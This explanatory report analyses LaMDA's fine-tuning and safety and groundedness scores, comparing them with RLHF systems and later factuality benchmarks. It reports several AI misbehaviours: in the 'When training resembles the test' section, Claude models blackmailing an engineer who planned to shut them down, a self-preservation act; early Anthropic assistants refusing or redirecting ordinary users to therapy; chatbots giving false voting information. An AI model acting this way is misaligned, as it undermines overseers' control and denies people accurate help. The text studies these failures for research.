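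However, a draft can send the search in the wrong direction. The user asked about Gascoigne's sculptures, but LaMDA used both of its queries to look for a connection to Miró that it had made up. A search for her work alone might have produced a better answer. LaMDA also has to detect that a claim needs checking. If it writes "User" straight away, the draft's mistakes reach the user. A system that always searches at least has some evidence when it writes.

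Shuster and colleagues also tried a combination, in which the system retrieves documents, writes a reply, uses that reply to retrieve more documents, and writes again. The second search resembles LaMDA's research step. Thoppilan and colleagues did not test a version of LaMDA that searched first, so their results show that looking things up helps, but not whether it works better before or after drafting a reply.

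### Later measures of groundedness

LaMDA's raters could accept any reliable source they found. A month before the LaMDA paper, Rashkin, Nikolaev and colleagues (2021) proposed a more exact test, Attributable to Identified Sources, in *Measuring Attribution in Natural Language Generation Models*. Matthew Lamm worked on both papers.

In the test, a rater first decides whether they can understand what the reply claims, then whether a given source supports all of it. The first step is necessary because most replies depend on the conversation around them. A rater can't check "He is 35" against a source until they have worked out that it means "Rafael Nadal is 35 years old in January 2022". Thoppilan and colleagues considered this approach more precise than their own.

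Google DeepMind later built a benchmark around a similar idea, described in *The FACTS Grounding Leaderboard* (2025). A model receives a request and a document of up to 32,000 tokens, and has to write a long answer using only that document. Other language models judge the answers. They disqualify those that don't do what the user asked, and count the rest as accurate only if the document supports everything in them. Like LaMDA's informativeness metric, disqualification keeps a model from scoring well by saying as little as possible.

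The original test had 1,719 examples and used one model each from Google, OpenAI and Anthropic as judges, according to the survey *From LLM Reasoning to Autonomous AI Agents* (2025). An early leader, Gemini 2.0 Flash, scored 83.6%. *The FACTS Leaderboard* (Cheng, Jacovi and colleagues, 2025) introduced a second version with better judges, so its scores are not comparable with the earlier ones. The paper also added tests of whether a model can answer questions with a search tool or from memory. The table gives some of its results from December 2025.

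| Model | With a supplied document | With a search tool | From memory |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 74.2% | 63.9% | 63.2% |
| GPT-5 | 69.6% | 77.7% | 55.8% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 69.0% | 83.8% | 76.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 62.1% | 73.2% | 30.6% |
| o3 | 36.2% | 74.8% | 57.1% |

Gemini 2.5 Pro had the highest score of any model with a supplied document, but it still failed about a quarter of the time. The rankings also differ between columns. For example, OpenAI's o3 did better than Gemini 2.5 Pro with a search tool but scored less than half as much with a supplied document. Finding the right fact and keeping to a source are evidently separate skills, and LaMDA's research step required both.

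### Chatbots' answers about voting

Chatbots that search the web and link to their sources are now common, and researchers used the US midterm elections of November 2026 to test them on questions with definite answers. The nonprofit Innovating for the Public Good commissioned a study of seven chatbots and search tools, including ChatGPT, Claude, Copilot and Gemini. Gardner (2026) reports in *New Analysis Finds AI Platforms Providing Voters With Inaccurate, Outdated Election Information* that the researchers had collected 151,872 answers with about 1.57 million citations, roughly ten per answer.

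The chatbots made mistakes even though they cited many sources. In a sample from October, 13.9% of the answers about how to vote were wrong or out of date, and 5.9% could have led someone to miss a deadline, go on the wrong day or skip a required step. On these questions, Claude was wrong or out of date about one time in three, Copilot one in four and ChatGPT one in ten. The chatbots also failed to answer 32% of voting questions in Spanish, compared with 14% of the same questions in English.

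McQue (2026) covered the study for NPR just before the election, in *AI chatbots are becoming political advisers. Their answers can mislead voters*. OpenAI and Anthropic disputed parts of the findings, according to Bot Mutiny's summary of the NPR story, *AI Chatbots Gave Wrong Voting Info and Candidate Lists Before Midterms* (2026).

In a separate test, The Washington Post asked six chatbots to make voter guides for addresses in every US county and analysed more than 3,000 of the guides (Schaul and Duncan, 2026, *We asked AI chatbots to make voter guides*). Almost half the guides did not name the voter's congressional district. Of those that did, 22% named the wrong one.

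Google's AI Mode, a chatbot built into its search engine, was one of the six. The company told the newspaper that its systems "automatically corroborate generated claims against trusted data sources", which sounds much like how LaMDA drafted an answer first and checked it afterwards. Google also lets its Gemini models use its search engine, a feature it calls grounding. But AI Mode placed an address in Maryland in the wrong district, then described a race there involving Steny Hoyer, a congressman who had announced his retirement in January.

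Some of the errors came from the sources. For an address in Burke County, Georgia, ChatGPT repeated a mistake from a website it cited, which listed the county in the wrong district. The site labelled much of its content as AI-generated, and the man who ran it told Schaul and Duncan that he was "just a guy with a laptop". The reply matched its source and linked to it, so it would have counted towards LaMDA's citation accuracy. It would have counted as grounded only if the rater accepted that website as an authority.

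## How much did fine-tuning improve LaMDA, and what do the numbers leave out?

Thoppilan and colleagues tested LaMDA at three sizes, before and after fine-tuning. Fine-tuning raised all six of their main scores at every size, and it improved safety much more than enlarging the model did. The results for factual accuracy are harder to interpret, because training the largest model to look things up led it to make many more supported claims but hardly reduced the number of unsupported ones.

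### Size against fine-tuning

The table gives scores as percentages for the smallest and largest models. "Ratings only" is a version that the researchers fine-tuned for quality and safety but did not teach to use the toolset.

| Model | Sensible | Specific | Interesting | Safe | Grounded | Informative |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pre-trained, 2 billion | 76.6 | 46.5 | 10.8 | 84.8 | 45.0 | 29.2 |
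| Pre-trained, 137 billion | 80.2 | 49.8 | 15.8 | 88.0 | 57.9 | 41.3 |
| Ratings only, 137 billion | 92.8 | 77.1 | 23.2 | 94.6 | 67.9 | 50.5 |
| Full LaMDA, 2 billion | 81.8 | 74.8 | 23.4 | 93.8 | 53.0 | 41.8 |
| Full LaMDA, 137 billion | 92.3 | 79.0 | 25.7 | 95.2 | 73.2 | 62.3 |

Without fine-tuning, the large model was only slightly safer than the small one, at 88.0% against 84.8%, despite being nearly 70 times larger. Fine-tuning raised the large model to 95.2% and the small one to 93.8%. The large model gave unsafe replies to about 175 of the 1,458 test messages before fine-tuning, and to about 70 after full fine-tuning.

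Fine-tuning the smallest model took only three hours on 16 chips. That time doesn't include the crowdworkers' labour, and the researchers describe collecting the ratings as expensive, slow and complex.

The smallest LaMDA beat the largest pre-trained model on safety and on all three quality ratings. It scored lower on groundedness (53.0% against 57.9%), even though it had the search system and the larger model did not. A search system helps only if the model writes a useful query and uses the result well. Groundedness rose by 20 points from the smallest fine-tuned model to the largest, compared with 13 points for the pre-trained models.

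Thoppilan and colleagues suggest that a pre-trained model might have to be several orders of magnitude larger to match LaMDA's 92.3% for sensibleness. A rough calculation supports this. Going from 2 billion to 137 billion parameters added 3.6 points, which left a gap of 12.1 points. If every further 70-fold increase also added 3.6 points, a model would have to be about a million times larger to close the gap. That is too far to extrapolate reliably, but it shows how slowly size alone was raising the score.

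The pre-trained models also chose each reply from 16 candidates, so LaMDA's advantage did not come simply from having several to choose from.

### What looking things up added

The largest model's groundedness rose from 57.9% to 67.9% before it could look anything up. The researchers don't explain this, but the sensibleness ratings may be the cause. Factually wrong replies counted as not making sense, so the discriminator could have learned to reject some false statements.

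Teaching the model to use the toolset then raised groundedness to 73.2%. The quality and safety scores moved by no more than 2.5 points, so this training did not undo the earlier gains. The model linked to a source in 65% of the replies that needed a link.

Groundedness and informativeness differ only in their denominators, so dividing informativeness by groundedness gives the share of replies that make claims about the world. For the large pre-trained model, this is

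41.3 / 57.9 = 0.713, or 71.3%.

Of all its replies, 41.3% made supported claims and 30.0% made unsupported ones. The next table gives the same shares for the other versions of the 137-billion-parameter model. Thoppilan and colleagues did not publish these shares, which are calculated from their figures.

| Model | Supported claims | Unsupported claims | No claims |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pre-trained | 41.3% | 30.0% | 28.7% |
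| Ratings only | 50.5% | 23.9% | 25.6% |
| Full LaMDA | 62.3% | 22.8% | 14.9% |

Fine-tuning on the ratings reduced unsupported claims by about six points. The research step reduced them by only one more point, but it increased supported claims by nearly 12 points, mostly by replacing replies that had made no claims. Someone chatting with full LaMDA would have learned more than from the version without tools, but would have seen unsupported claims almost as often.

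The smallest model gained even less. Its groundedness rose from 45% to 53%, but the share of its replies with unsupported claims also rose, from 35.7% to 37.1%, because it made claims in 79% of its replies after fine-tuning, up from 65% before.

Some of full LaMDA's unsupported claims may have been true, since a broken link was enough to fail a reply. Any reply with a link also counted as making a claim, so part of the apparent increase in claims may come from links added to replies that would otherwise have counted as small talk. The research step could also correct one draft and introduce a mistake into another, and the totals don't show these changes separately.

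### How much could be chance?

Each score comes from a limited number of test messages, and a different selection would have given a slightly different result. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, sets out the standard way to estimate this uncertainty for language models. If a share p of n replies passes a test, then

standard error = √(p × (1 − p) / n).

For the difference between two models A and B, the standard errors combine as

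standard error of the difference = √(SE_A² + SE_B²).

Multiplying the result by 1.96 gives the usual 95% margin. If the difference is smaller than its margin, chance could easily explain it.

The safety test had 1,458 messages and the groundedness test 784. Since groundedness counts only replies with claims, its sample was smaller still, at roughly 560 to 670 replies for the largest model. Miller's formulas give these margins:

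| Comparison | Change in points | Margin |
|---|---|---|
| Safety, pre-trained, 2 billion to 137 billion | +3.2 | ±2.5 |
| Safety, 137 billion, pre-trained to full LaMDA | +7.2 | ±2.0 |
| Safety, full LaMDA, 2 billion to 137 billion | +1.4 | ±1.7 |
| Groundedness, pre-trained to ratings only | +10.0 | ±5.6 |
| Groundedness, ratings only to full LaMDA | +5.3 | ±5.1 |
| Informativeness, ratings only to full LaMDA | +11.8 | ±4.9 |
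| Unsupported claims, ratings only to full LaMDA | −1.1 | ±4.2 |

Fine-tuning improved safety by much more than chance would explain. The research step clearly increased informativeness, but its effect on groundedness only just exceeds the margin of error, and there is no good evidence that it changed the share of unsupported claims. Thoppilan and colleagues write that scaling together with safety fine-tuning significantly improves safety. On these figures, most of that improvement came from fine-tuning, since a fine-tuned model with 2 billion parameters was almost as safe as one with 137 billion.

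These margins are probably somewhat too wide, because every model replied to the same messages. Comparing models message by message removes much of the variation caused by some messages being harder than others, but it requires the individual results. For readers who have only the published scores, *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (Wang, 2025) offers the rule of thumb that, in many tests, the standard error of this paired difference is about the same as that of a single model's score. By this rule, the margins for safety would shrink by about 30%, and the difference between the small and large LaMDA would just exceed its margin. But Wang's examples include tests of coding and mathematics, and the rule may not hold for crowdworkers' opinions.

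Related test items can make the true standard error larger than the simple estimate. Miller found that it can be three times as large when many questions concern the same passage of text. This should matter little for LaMDA's safety test, because its 1,458 messages came from 1,166 different conversations.

### Mount Everest and the music guide

Thoppilan and colleagues also tested LaMDA in two roles. In one, it pretended to be Mount Everest and taught people about the mountain. They set this up with a single greeting, "Hi, I'm Mount Everest. What would you like to know about me?" In the other, it recommended music, after a few example exchanges that showed the intended style. They gave the pre-trained model the same introductions.

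Crowdworkers chatted with the four agents for 600 turns in total. Three other crowdworkers then judged whether each reply suited the agent's role and whether it was helpful, meaning correct and useful.

| Agent | Helpful | In role |
|---|---|---|
| LaMDA as Mount Everest | 65% | 91% |
| Pre-trained model as Mount Everest | 18% | 85% |
| LaMDA as music guide | 57% | 89% |
| Pre-trained model as music guide | 31% | 84% |

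The pre-trained model stayed in role nearly as well as LaMDA. With only about 150 turns per agent, the differences of five or six points between their scores could be chance. But staying in role did not make the pre-trained model's replies useful. When it played Mount Everest and someone asked how tall it was, it said it was the highest peak on Earth and added, "You are probably not worthy of such information yet." LaMDA, playing the same role, answered that it was over 29,000 feet above sea level.

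The gains in helpfulness, 47 points for Everest and 26 for music, are far too large to be chance. They are also some of the better evidence that fine-tuning had a general effect, because LaMDA had not learned to predict ratings of helpfulness in a role. The researchers also had the system favour candidate responses that contained YouTube links, which may explain part of the music gain.

Both LaMDA agents still made frequent mistakes. About 30% of replies from the agent playing Mount Everest contained facts that crowdworkers could not trace to a known source. It also sometimes referred to itself in the third person, which the researchers put down to training data in which nearly all the speakers are people. The music guide failed to recommend any music in about 9% of its replies and gave a broken link in about 7%.

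### Comparison with crowdworkers

For a human baseline, crowdworkers wrote replies to a sample of the same test conversations. The researchers told them to be safe, sensible, specific, interesting, grounded and informative, and to use any tools they needed. Other crowdworkers rated the replies. LaMDA scored close to the human writers on several measures and above them on interestingness, but well below them on safety and groundedness.

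LaMDA scored higher on informativeness than people without a search tool and much lower than people with one. The second comparison is fairer because LaMDA could search too. People with the tool were evidently much better at finding facts and using them in a reply.

LaMDA averaged 85.7% for sensibleness and specificity, close to the 86% that Meena's developers had measured for people. The two scores are not directly comparable, because the human score came from free conversation between volunteers, while LaMDA was completing short, fixed fragments of dialogue.

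LaMDA scored higher than the human writers on interestingness, but its score was only 25.7%, so raters found about three-quarters of its replies uninteresting. Thoppilan and colleagues also call the human baseline weak, because the writers had little training and no financial incentive to write memorable replies.

It is hard to know how much better pay would have helped. *ChatBench* (2025), a study of how people answer questions alone and with a chatbot, compared a pilot that rewarded correct answers with one that did not. Accuracy was slightly higher with rewards in 19 of 27 comparisons on maths questions. Rewards might have mattered more for LaMDA's human writers, because being witty is a different task from getting a sum right. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a reporting standard for tests of chemical and biological risks from AI, asks developers to describe the incentives they gave human participants.

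Even well-paid writers would have been at a disadvantage, because LaMDA's discriminator had learned from thousands of earlier ratings and the human writers had no such guide to what the raters liked. *HUME* (2025), a comparison of people and models on language tasks, describes a similar problem. In one test of identifying emotions in text, the best model scored 75.4 and people 45.8, but the human annotators agreed with each other only weakly. The study suggests that the model may have learned quirks in the labels without understanding emotions any better than people do. LaMDA's score likewise shows that it could please this group of raters, but not necessarily that it was more interesting than a person.

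### Limits of the safety test

LaMDA scored 95.2% for safety on messages from people who were trying to provoke it. Thoppilan and colleagues describe the safety and groundedness tests as especially difficult by design. Ordinary users would probably have seen unsafe replies less often than the remaining 4.8% suggests.

A determined attacker would probably have gotten unsafe replies more often. In the test, LaMDA wrote one reply to a fixed conversation, but an attacker can read the reply and try again. If each attempt had an independent 4.8% chance of producing an unsafe reply, ten attempts would produce at least one 39% of the time. Real attempts are not independent, and a skilled attacker would learn from each failure.

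The test messages were also very similar to the training data, because the researchers took both from the same collection of adversarial conversations, written by the same group of participants under the same instructions. A high score shows that LaMDA had learned to handle the kinds of provocation those participants thought of, but it is weak evidence that the model could handle other kinds.

The safety score gave every unsafe reply the same weight, so it could also improve while the most serious failures became more common. Suppose a model swears in 60 replies and gives dangerous instructions in 5. If a new version swears in 10 and gives dangerous instructions in 20, the number of unsafe replies falls from 65 to 30, and the safety score rises.

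The safety objectives were all prohibitions, so a reply could satisfy them without helping someone who needed it. LaMDA's suggestion that a depressed user watch stand-up comedy doesn't obviously break any of them. When a tester asked why consent to sex is necessary, the fine-tuned model replied that it depends on what the person means by "consent", then discussed legal definitions. The researchers don't report how crowdworkers rated these replies.

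The ban on medical advice could also count against a good reply, such as the fine-tuned LaMDA's advice to see a doctor about a kidney infection instead of relying on essential oils.

### A test with outside prompts

Thoppilan and colleagues also tested LaMDA on questions from outside Google, taken from *Process for Adapting Language Models to Society (PALMS) with Values-Targeted Datasets* (Solaiman and Dennison, 2021). That paper has 40 test questions on sensitive subjects, written to expose weaknesses in OpenAI's GPT-3. The average toxicity of LaMDA's replies, measured by the same automatic method, fell from 0.19 for the pre-trained model to 0.14 for the fine-tuned one.

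The method uses the Perspective API, a classifier that estimates the probability that a reader would find a text toxic. It gives scores from 0 to 1 for toxicity, severe toxicity, threats and insults, and the published figure is their average. The improvement suggests that LaMDA's fine-tuning had some effect beyond Google's own test messages, although a difference of 0.05 on so few questions is modest evidence.

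Toxicity is also much narrower than safety. The pre-trained model's advice to use uranium for a kidney infection was dangerous but contained no insult or threat. Solaiman and Dennison warn that the classifier has biases, such as flagging harmless mentions of identity groups and rating African American English as more toxic.

Their experiment also had a control that LaMDA's lacked. They fine-tuned one copy of GPT-3 on 80 carefully written answers that reflected a chosen set of values, and another on 100 neutral extracts from books and Wikipedia. The answers reduced toxicity the most, but the extracts also reduced it somewhat, so good writing on any subject was apparently enough to make a small difference. Thoppilan and colleagues don't report fine-tuning any version of LaMDA on ordinary, unselected dialogue, so their results don't show how much of its improvement depended on the crowdworkers'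 safety ratings.

### Failures too rare for the test

A test with 1,458 messages can easily miss a rare failure. If one provocative message in 10,000 led to a disastrous reply, the test would have only about a 14% chance of including such a message, but a chatbot that received a million provocative messages would give about 100 disastrous replies.

Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, developed a way to estimate such risks from a small test. Instead of checking one reply to each message, they estimate p, the probability that the message will produce a harmful reply. Even a message that the model nearly always handles well has some small value of p. They convert it into a risk score,

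ψ = −log(−log p),

which rises as p rises. Among the riskiest messages, the share that exceed a given score follows a roughly straight line on a logarithmic scale:

log(share of messages with a score above ψ) ≈ aψ + b

The researchers fit the constants a and b to the ten highest scores in the test, then extended the line to estimate the worst case among many more messages. They tried this on requests for dangerous chemical and biological information. When they used 900 messages to predict the highest risk among 90,000, 86% of forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value.

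The forecast can fail if the test lacks a rare kind of message that users will eventually send. In *Training Agents to Fail Predictably*, Schwarzer and Niekum (2026) used the method on real user messages marked as toxic to estimate the highest probability that a reply would begin with an offensive word. The forecasts were too low for all eleven language models they tested. LaMDA's safety data had a similar gap, because most participants had found only common problems.

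### When training resembles the test

*Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026), a more recent study from Anthropic, shows that a test can be misleading when it closely resembles the training data. The researchers tested Claude Sonnet 4 on fictional dilemmas in which an AI system could reach its goal by doing something unethical, such as blackmailing an engineer who planned to shut it down. The model misbehaved in 22% of these tests. The researchers then fine-tuned it on about 10,000 similar generated dilemmas in which the AI behaved well. Misbehaviour fell to 15%, and to about 3% when the training examples also included the AI's ethical reasoning.

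This training did not reduce misbehaviour in separate automated audits that covered a wider range of situations. The researchers consider such training risky because it can keep a problem from showing up in the test without fixing it in general. They saw the same pattern in a released model, Claude Sonnet 4.5. After training on dilemmas like those in the test, it almost never resorted to blackmail, but in very different situations it still misbehaved much more often than the later Claude Opus 4.5.

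Examples less similar to the test worked better. In these, a user faced an ethical dilemma and Claude gave advice, so the AI had no opportunity to misbehave. With only 3 million tokens of this material, the model did as well on the original test as it had with 85 million tokens of test-like dilemmas, and it did better in the audits.

Anthropic's results show that a good score on messages from the same source as the training data is weak evidence of safety elsewhere. They don't imply that LaMDA's safety training failed outside the test, because LaMDA was a much simpler system and its safety filter checked every candidate response it wrote. The drop in toxicity on the PALMS questions is better evidence of LaMDA's safety outside the test, but the drop was small and toxicity is a narrow measure.

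## How does LaMDA's method compare with reinforcement learning from human feedback?

LaMDA's developers used human ratings mainly to choose among replies the network had already written. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), developers use human judgments to change the network itself, so that its first reply is usually good. OpenAI applied RLHF to GPT-3 to produce InstructGPT. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) described InstructGPT about two months after the LaMDA paper came out.

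### Training InstructGPT

OpenAI hired about 40 contractors and trained InstructGPT in three stages:

1. The contractors wrote good answers to prompts, such as a request for a short story about a frog. OpenAI fine-tuned GPT-3 on these demonstrations, which covered about 13,000 prompts.
2. For another 33,000 prompts, the contractors ranked between four and nine answers from best to worst. OpenAI used the rankings to train a reward model, a network that takes in a prompt and an answer and produces a single number.
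3. The fine-tuned model wrote answers to 31,000 further prompts, and the reward model scored them. A reinforcement learning algorithm called proximal policy optimisation, or PPO, then adjusted the network to make high-scoring answers more likely.

A ranking of four answers contains six pairs, and a ranking of nine contains 36. For each pair, the reward model's loss is

loss = −log σ(r(x, better answer) − r(x, worse answer)).

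Here, x is the prompt, r is the reward, and σ again turns any number into one between 0 and 1. Only differences between scores have a meaning. If the better answer scores one point more than the worse one, the reward model predicts that 73% of people would prefer it, because σ(1) = 0.73.

In the third stage, training maximises

objective = E[r(x, y) − β log(π(y | x) / π₀(y | x))] + γ E[log π(z)].

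E is an average, y is an answer, π is the model in training, and π₀ is the model at the end of the first stage. The term with β is a penalty for moving away from π₀. Suppose β is 0.1, and training has raised the probability of an answer from one in a million to one in a thousand. The ratio is 1,000 and its natural logarithm is 6.9, so the penalty is 0.69, and the change is worthwhile only if the answer's reward is high enough to outweigh it. OpenAI added the penalty because a reward model can be inaccurate on answers unlike those it was trained on.

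In the last part, z is ordinary pre-training text. Without this part, reinforcement learning made the model worse at some standard tests, including reading comprehension and translation from French. Including it reversed most of this decline.

Contractors preferred InstructGPT's answers to GPT-3's 85% of the time, or 71% when GPT-3's prompt included examples of good answers. They also preferred InstructGPT with 1.3 billion parameters to GPT-3 with 175 billion. Similarly, the smallest fine-tuned LaMDA model scored higher on quality and safety than the largest one without fine-tuning.

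Both methods took little computation compared with pre-training. For the largest InstructGPT model, the first stage, fine-tuning on demonstrations, used 0.13% as much computation as GPT-3's pre-training, and the final stage used 1.6%. LaMDA's fine-tuning took about 0.16% of its pre-training chip time, a share close to that of InstructGPT's first stage alone.

The two systems differ in several ways:

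| | LaMDA | InstructGPT |
|---|---|---|
| What people judged | Named qualities, yes or no | Which answer was better overall |
| How the system combined the judgments | Safety threshold, then a quality score | One reward |
| Where the judgments took effect | Choice of reply, and selection of training dialogue | The network's weights |
| Replies written for each message | Several | One |
| What the data asked for | Open conversation | Following instructions |

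### Named qualities or an overall preference

A LaMDA rating shows what is wrong with a reply, while a ranking shows only that people liked one answer more than another. Thoppilan and colleagues say that identifying the fault helps with debugging, because they could look through replies that scored badly on safety or groundedness and develop a remedy for that fault.

However, yes-or-no ratings cannot distinguish between two replies that both pass. If two explanations of how to throw a ball are both sensible, specific and interesting, they get the same labels, even if one is much clearer and anyone comparing them side by side would notice. LaMDA ranked such replies by the predicted probability of a "yes", but that is an estimate of how likely raters are to approve of a reply, not of how good it is.

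Training on overall preferences can also reward bad replies. *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones and colleagues, 2022) describes an assistant that Anthropic trained on crowdworkers' choices between two replies. The researchers told the crowdworkers that lying isn't helpful, but many still preferred replies with web links that didn't work. Those replies would have failed LaMDA's groundedness test.

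Anthropic's reward models, which it calls preference models, developed the same weakness. In one test, a person asks how US presidential elections work. In one reply, the assistant says it doesn't know and suggests a web search. In the other, it gives a fluent but wrong explanation, claiming that there are 270 electors and that a candidate needs 250 of their votes to win. The correct numbers are 538 and 270. The preference models gave the second reply a much higher score. Asking raters separately whether sources support each claim, as Google did for LaMDA, would have been more likely to catch these errors.

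LaMDA's labels also combined more opinions. Three or five people rated each reply, while most of InstructGPT's comparisons came from one contractor each. OpenAI's contractors agreed with each other about 73% of the time. At Anthropic, researchers and crowdworkers agreed only about 63% of the time, when random guessing would give 50% agreement.

### A safety threshold or a single reward

InstructGPT's reward model combined everything the contractors cared about into one score. During training, OpenAI asked the contractors to put helpfulness first, even when a request might lead to harm, whereas LaMDA's safety rules applied whatever the user wanted. When users asked InstructGPT to be respectful, it produced about 25% fewer toxic outputs than GPT-3. Without that request, it was about as toxic as GPT-3, and when users asked for toxic text, it was much more toxic than GPT-3.

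This contrast comes from what OpenAI asked its contractors to value. RLHF can also train a model to refuse. Bai and colleagues collected separate comparisons for helpfulness and harmlessness. A preference model trained on only one of these did much worse than chance on the other, so the two aims often conflicted. Training on a mixture worked better, but some early versions of the assistant became far too cautious and recommended therapy to people who expressed even slight displeasure.

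Bai and colleagues think these versions had over-optimised harmlessness, because refusing is easier to learn than being helpful. The data made this worse because crowdworkers in the harmlessness task picked the *more* harmful of two replies, so the assistant learned what to avoid but saw few examples of a good response to a harmful request. The researchers wanted it to explain the problem with such a request and perhaps talk the person out of it. They partly corrected the imbalance by training on a larger share of helpfulness prompts.

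LaMDA's threshold has the advantage that extra caution doesn't raise a reply's rank once it is safe enough to pass, so the system ranks the remaining candidates on quality alone. But a threshold depends on the discriminator being accurate near the cut-off. If the limit is 0.80, the system drops an excellent reply with a predicted safety of 0.79 and may show a dull one with 0.81.

### The cost of each reply

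If LaMDA writes 16 candidates of 20 tokens each, it generates 320 tokens to show the user 20. A model trained with RLHF can generate just the 20. *Improving alignment of dialogue agents via targeted human judgements* (Glaese, McAleese and colleagues, 2022), a paper on DeepMind's chatbot Sparrow, describes this trade-off. Choosing among candidates takes a lot of computation for every reply, while reinforcement learning takes a lot during training but adds none when the chatbot replies.

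Choosing among candidate responses also makes people wait longer. Some of Anthropic's crowdworkers chatted with a version that picked the best of several candidates, usually 16. They told Anthropic it was slower, and the company raised their pay to compensate.

On the other hand, selection is easy to adjust. A developer who finds LaMDA too bland can give interestingness more weight, and the change will take effect with the next reply, whereas RLHF would require more training.

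### Chat or instructions

LaMDA's crowdworkers held conversations, whereas most of InstructGPT's prompts came from OpenAI's customers, who wanted work done. Requests to generate text made up 46% of the prompts used for the reward model, brainstorming 11%, and chat only 8%. InstructGPT's advantage over an ordinary language model therefore came partly from training on the kinds of task its users wanted.

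Google had already taught LaMDA's pre-trained model to follow instructions. In 2021, a team at the company fine-tuned the 137-billion-parameter model on more than 60 existing language datasets, which they had rewritten as instructions. For example, a translation dataset became a series of requests to translate a sentence. They called the result FLAN and the method instruction tuning. The training used no reward model or reinforcement learning, and it made the model much better at kinds of task that were not in its training data.

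Ouyang and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-3 on FLAN's data and compared it with InstructGPT. On prompts from OpenAI's customers, contractors preferred InstructGPT 78% of the time, though it had an advantage because it had learned from similar prompts. The researchers point out that FLAN's datasets concentrate on tasks a computer can mark, such as classification and question answering. These made up only about 18% of what the customers wanted, while open-ended writing and brainstorming made up about 57%.

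### How far can selection move a model?

LaMDA's filter and ranking are a version of best-of-n, which means sampling n candidates and keeping the one that a learned scorer rates highest. Best-of-n can change a model's behaviour only up to a simple mathematical limit.

Each reply the model could write to a message can be given a position u between 0 and 1, equal to the probability that a random reply from the model scores lower. A random candidate is equally likely to fall anywhere in this range. For the highest-scoring of n candidates, the probability density at position u is n × uⁿ⁻¹, which is concentrated near the top.

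The Kullback–Leibler divergence, or KL, measures how far one set of probabilities has moved from another. It is the average logarithm of the ratio between the new probability and the old one, taken over replies from the new system. For best-of-n,

KL = ∫₀¹ n uⁿ⁻¹ log(n uⁿ⁻¹) du = log n − (n − 1)/n.

The formula is exact if no two candidates ever have the same score. A real model sometimes writes the same reply twice, which makes the extra candidates less useful, so in practice the formula gives an upper bound on the divergence.

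| Candidates | Maximum divergence |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0 |
| 4 | 0.64 |
| 16 | 1.84 |
| 64 | 3.17 |
| 1,000 | 5.91 |
| 60,000 | 10.00 |

The unit is the nat because the logarithms are natural. LaMDA's pre-trained model drew 16 candidates, so its limit was 1.84 nats. It ranked them by its own probabilities instead of human ratings, but the limit is the same for any fixed ranking.

Best-of-n also can't make any reply more than n times as likely as before. If the model would write a certain reply once in a million attempts, choosing from 16 candidates can raise that to at most 16 in a million. This protects against strange replies that happen to score well, but it also means selection will rarely find a good reply that the model almost never writes.

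Reinforcement learning has no such limit. Bai and colleagues report that the divergence in their training was typically below 100 nats, and best-of-n would need more than a billion candidates to reach 20 nats.

### WebGPT and GopherCite

Thoppilan and colleagues did not train a version of LaMDA with RLHF, and the best-known early RLHF systems started from pre-trained models from companies other than Google. Anthropic ran its assistant on some prompts from the LaMDA paper. For each prompt, it generated 17 replies and printed the one that its preference model ranked in the middle. It published these replies as samples, without scores. The most useful evidence comes from experiments that applied both selection and reinforcement learning to the same pre-trained model.

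OpenAI did this with WebGPT, a version of GPT-3 that answers questions with the help of a text-only web browser. In *WebGPT*, Nakano, Hilton and colleagues (2021) first trained it to imitate about 6,000 demonstrations by people using the browser. They then trained a reward model on people's choices between pairs of answers. When the researchers used the reward model to pick the best of 64 answers, people preferred the result to the imitation model's answer 68% of the time. When they used it for reinforcement learning and generated only one answer, people preferred that answer to the imitation model's 58% of the time. Combining the two methods was hardly better than picking the best of 64 alone.

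The comparison was unequal because best-of-64 used far more computation for each question. Nakano and colleagues suggest that the extra attempts also let the system visit more websites and then judge what it had found. The reward model may also have been harder for selection to exploit, because it was trained mostly on answers from the imitation model and from best-of-n.

DeepMind ran a similar experiment with GopherCite, a 280-billion-parameter model that answers a question and supports its answer with a word-for-word quotation from a web page. In *Teaching language models to support answers with verified quotes*, Menick, Trebacz and colleagues (2022) tested it on 115 short factual questions and 121 that required an explanation. The table gives the percentage of answers that raters found both plausible and supported by the quotation.

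| Method | Factual questions | Explanatory questions |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning, one answer | 50.4% | 36.4% |
| Reinforcement learning, one answer | 60.9% | 46.3% |
| Fine-tuning, best of 64 | 80.0% | 57.9% |
| Reinforcement learning, best of several | 74.8% | 66.9% |

The system in the last row chose from 64 answers to the factual questions and 16 to the explanatory ones.

Choosing from many answers helped considerably more than reinforcement learning did. The benefit of adding reinforcement learning to selection is less clear. It appeared to hurt on factual questions and help on explanatory ones, but each score has a margin of error of 6 to 8 points, so either difference could be due to chance. Menick and colleagues suggest that reinforcement learning made the answers less varied, which leaves less to choose from. They also used more explanatory questions in the reinforcement learning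 stage.

GopherCite also had a threshold, but for quality instead of safety. If even its best answer had a low reward, the system replied "I don't know". When it attempted only the 70% of questions where its answers had the highest rewards, more than 90% of its factual answers and more than 80% of its explanations passed.

A quotation can support a false answer. When asked what drinking Red Bull gives you, GopherCite answered "wings" and quoted the company's slogan. On a set of questions designed to draw out common misconceptions, raters found 59% of its answers plausible and supported, but only 22% both true and informative. LaMDA's groundedness metric had the same weakness, since it measured agreement with sources rather than truth.

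Anthropic's evidence, unlike WebGPT's, favors reinforcement learning. Bai and colleagues estimate that their best RLHF models did about as well as best-of-64, or better, while writing only one reply. They call this a very rough comparison because the two systems had learned from different data at different stages of the project. Together, these experiments suggest that selection works well when there is enough computation for dozens of candidates, and that reinforcement learning can provide at least some of the benefit with less computation per reply.

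### Sparrow

Sparrow came closest to combining LaMDA's ideas with RLHF. Glaese and colleagues built Sparrow from Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter language model, and gave it 23 rules, which they say resemble LaMDA's safety objectives. Some were less sweeping, such as the rule on financial advice, which allowed general questions about investment where LaMDA's had no exceptions. Another rule barred Sparrow from claiming to have feelings, opinions or religious beliefs, whereas LaMDA's raters could treat such claims as part of an invented character.

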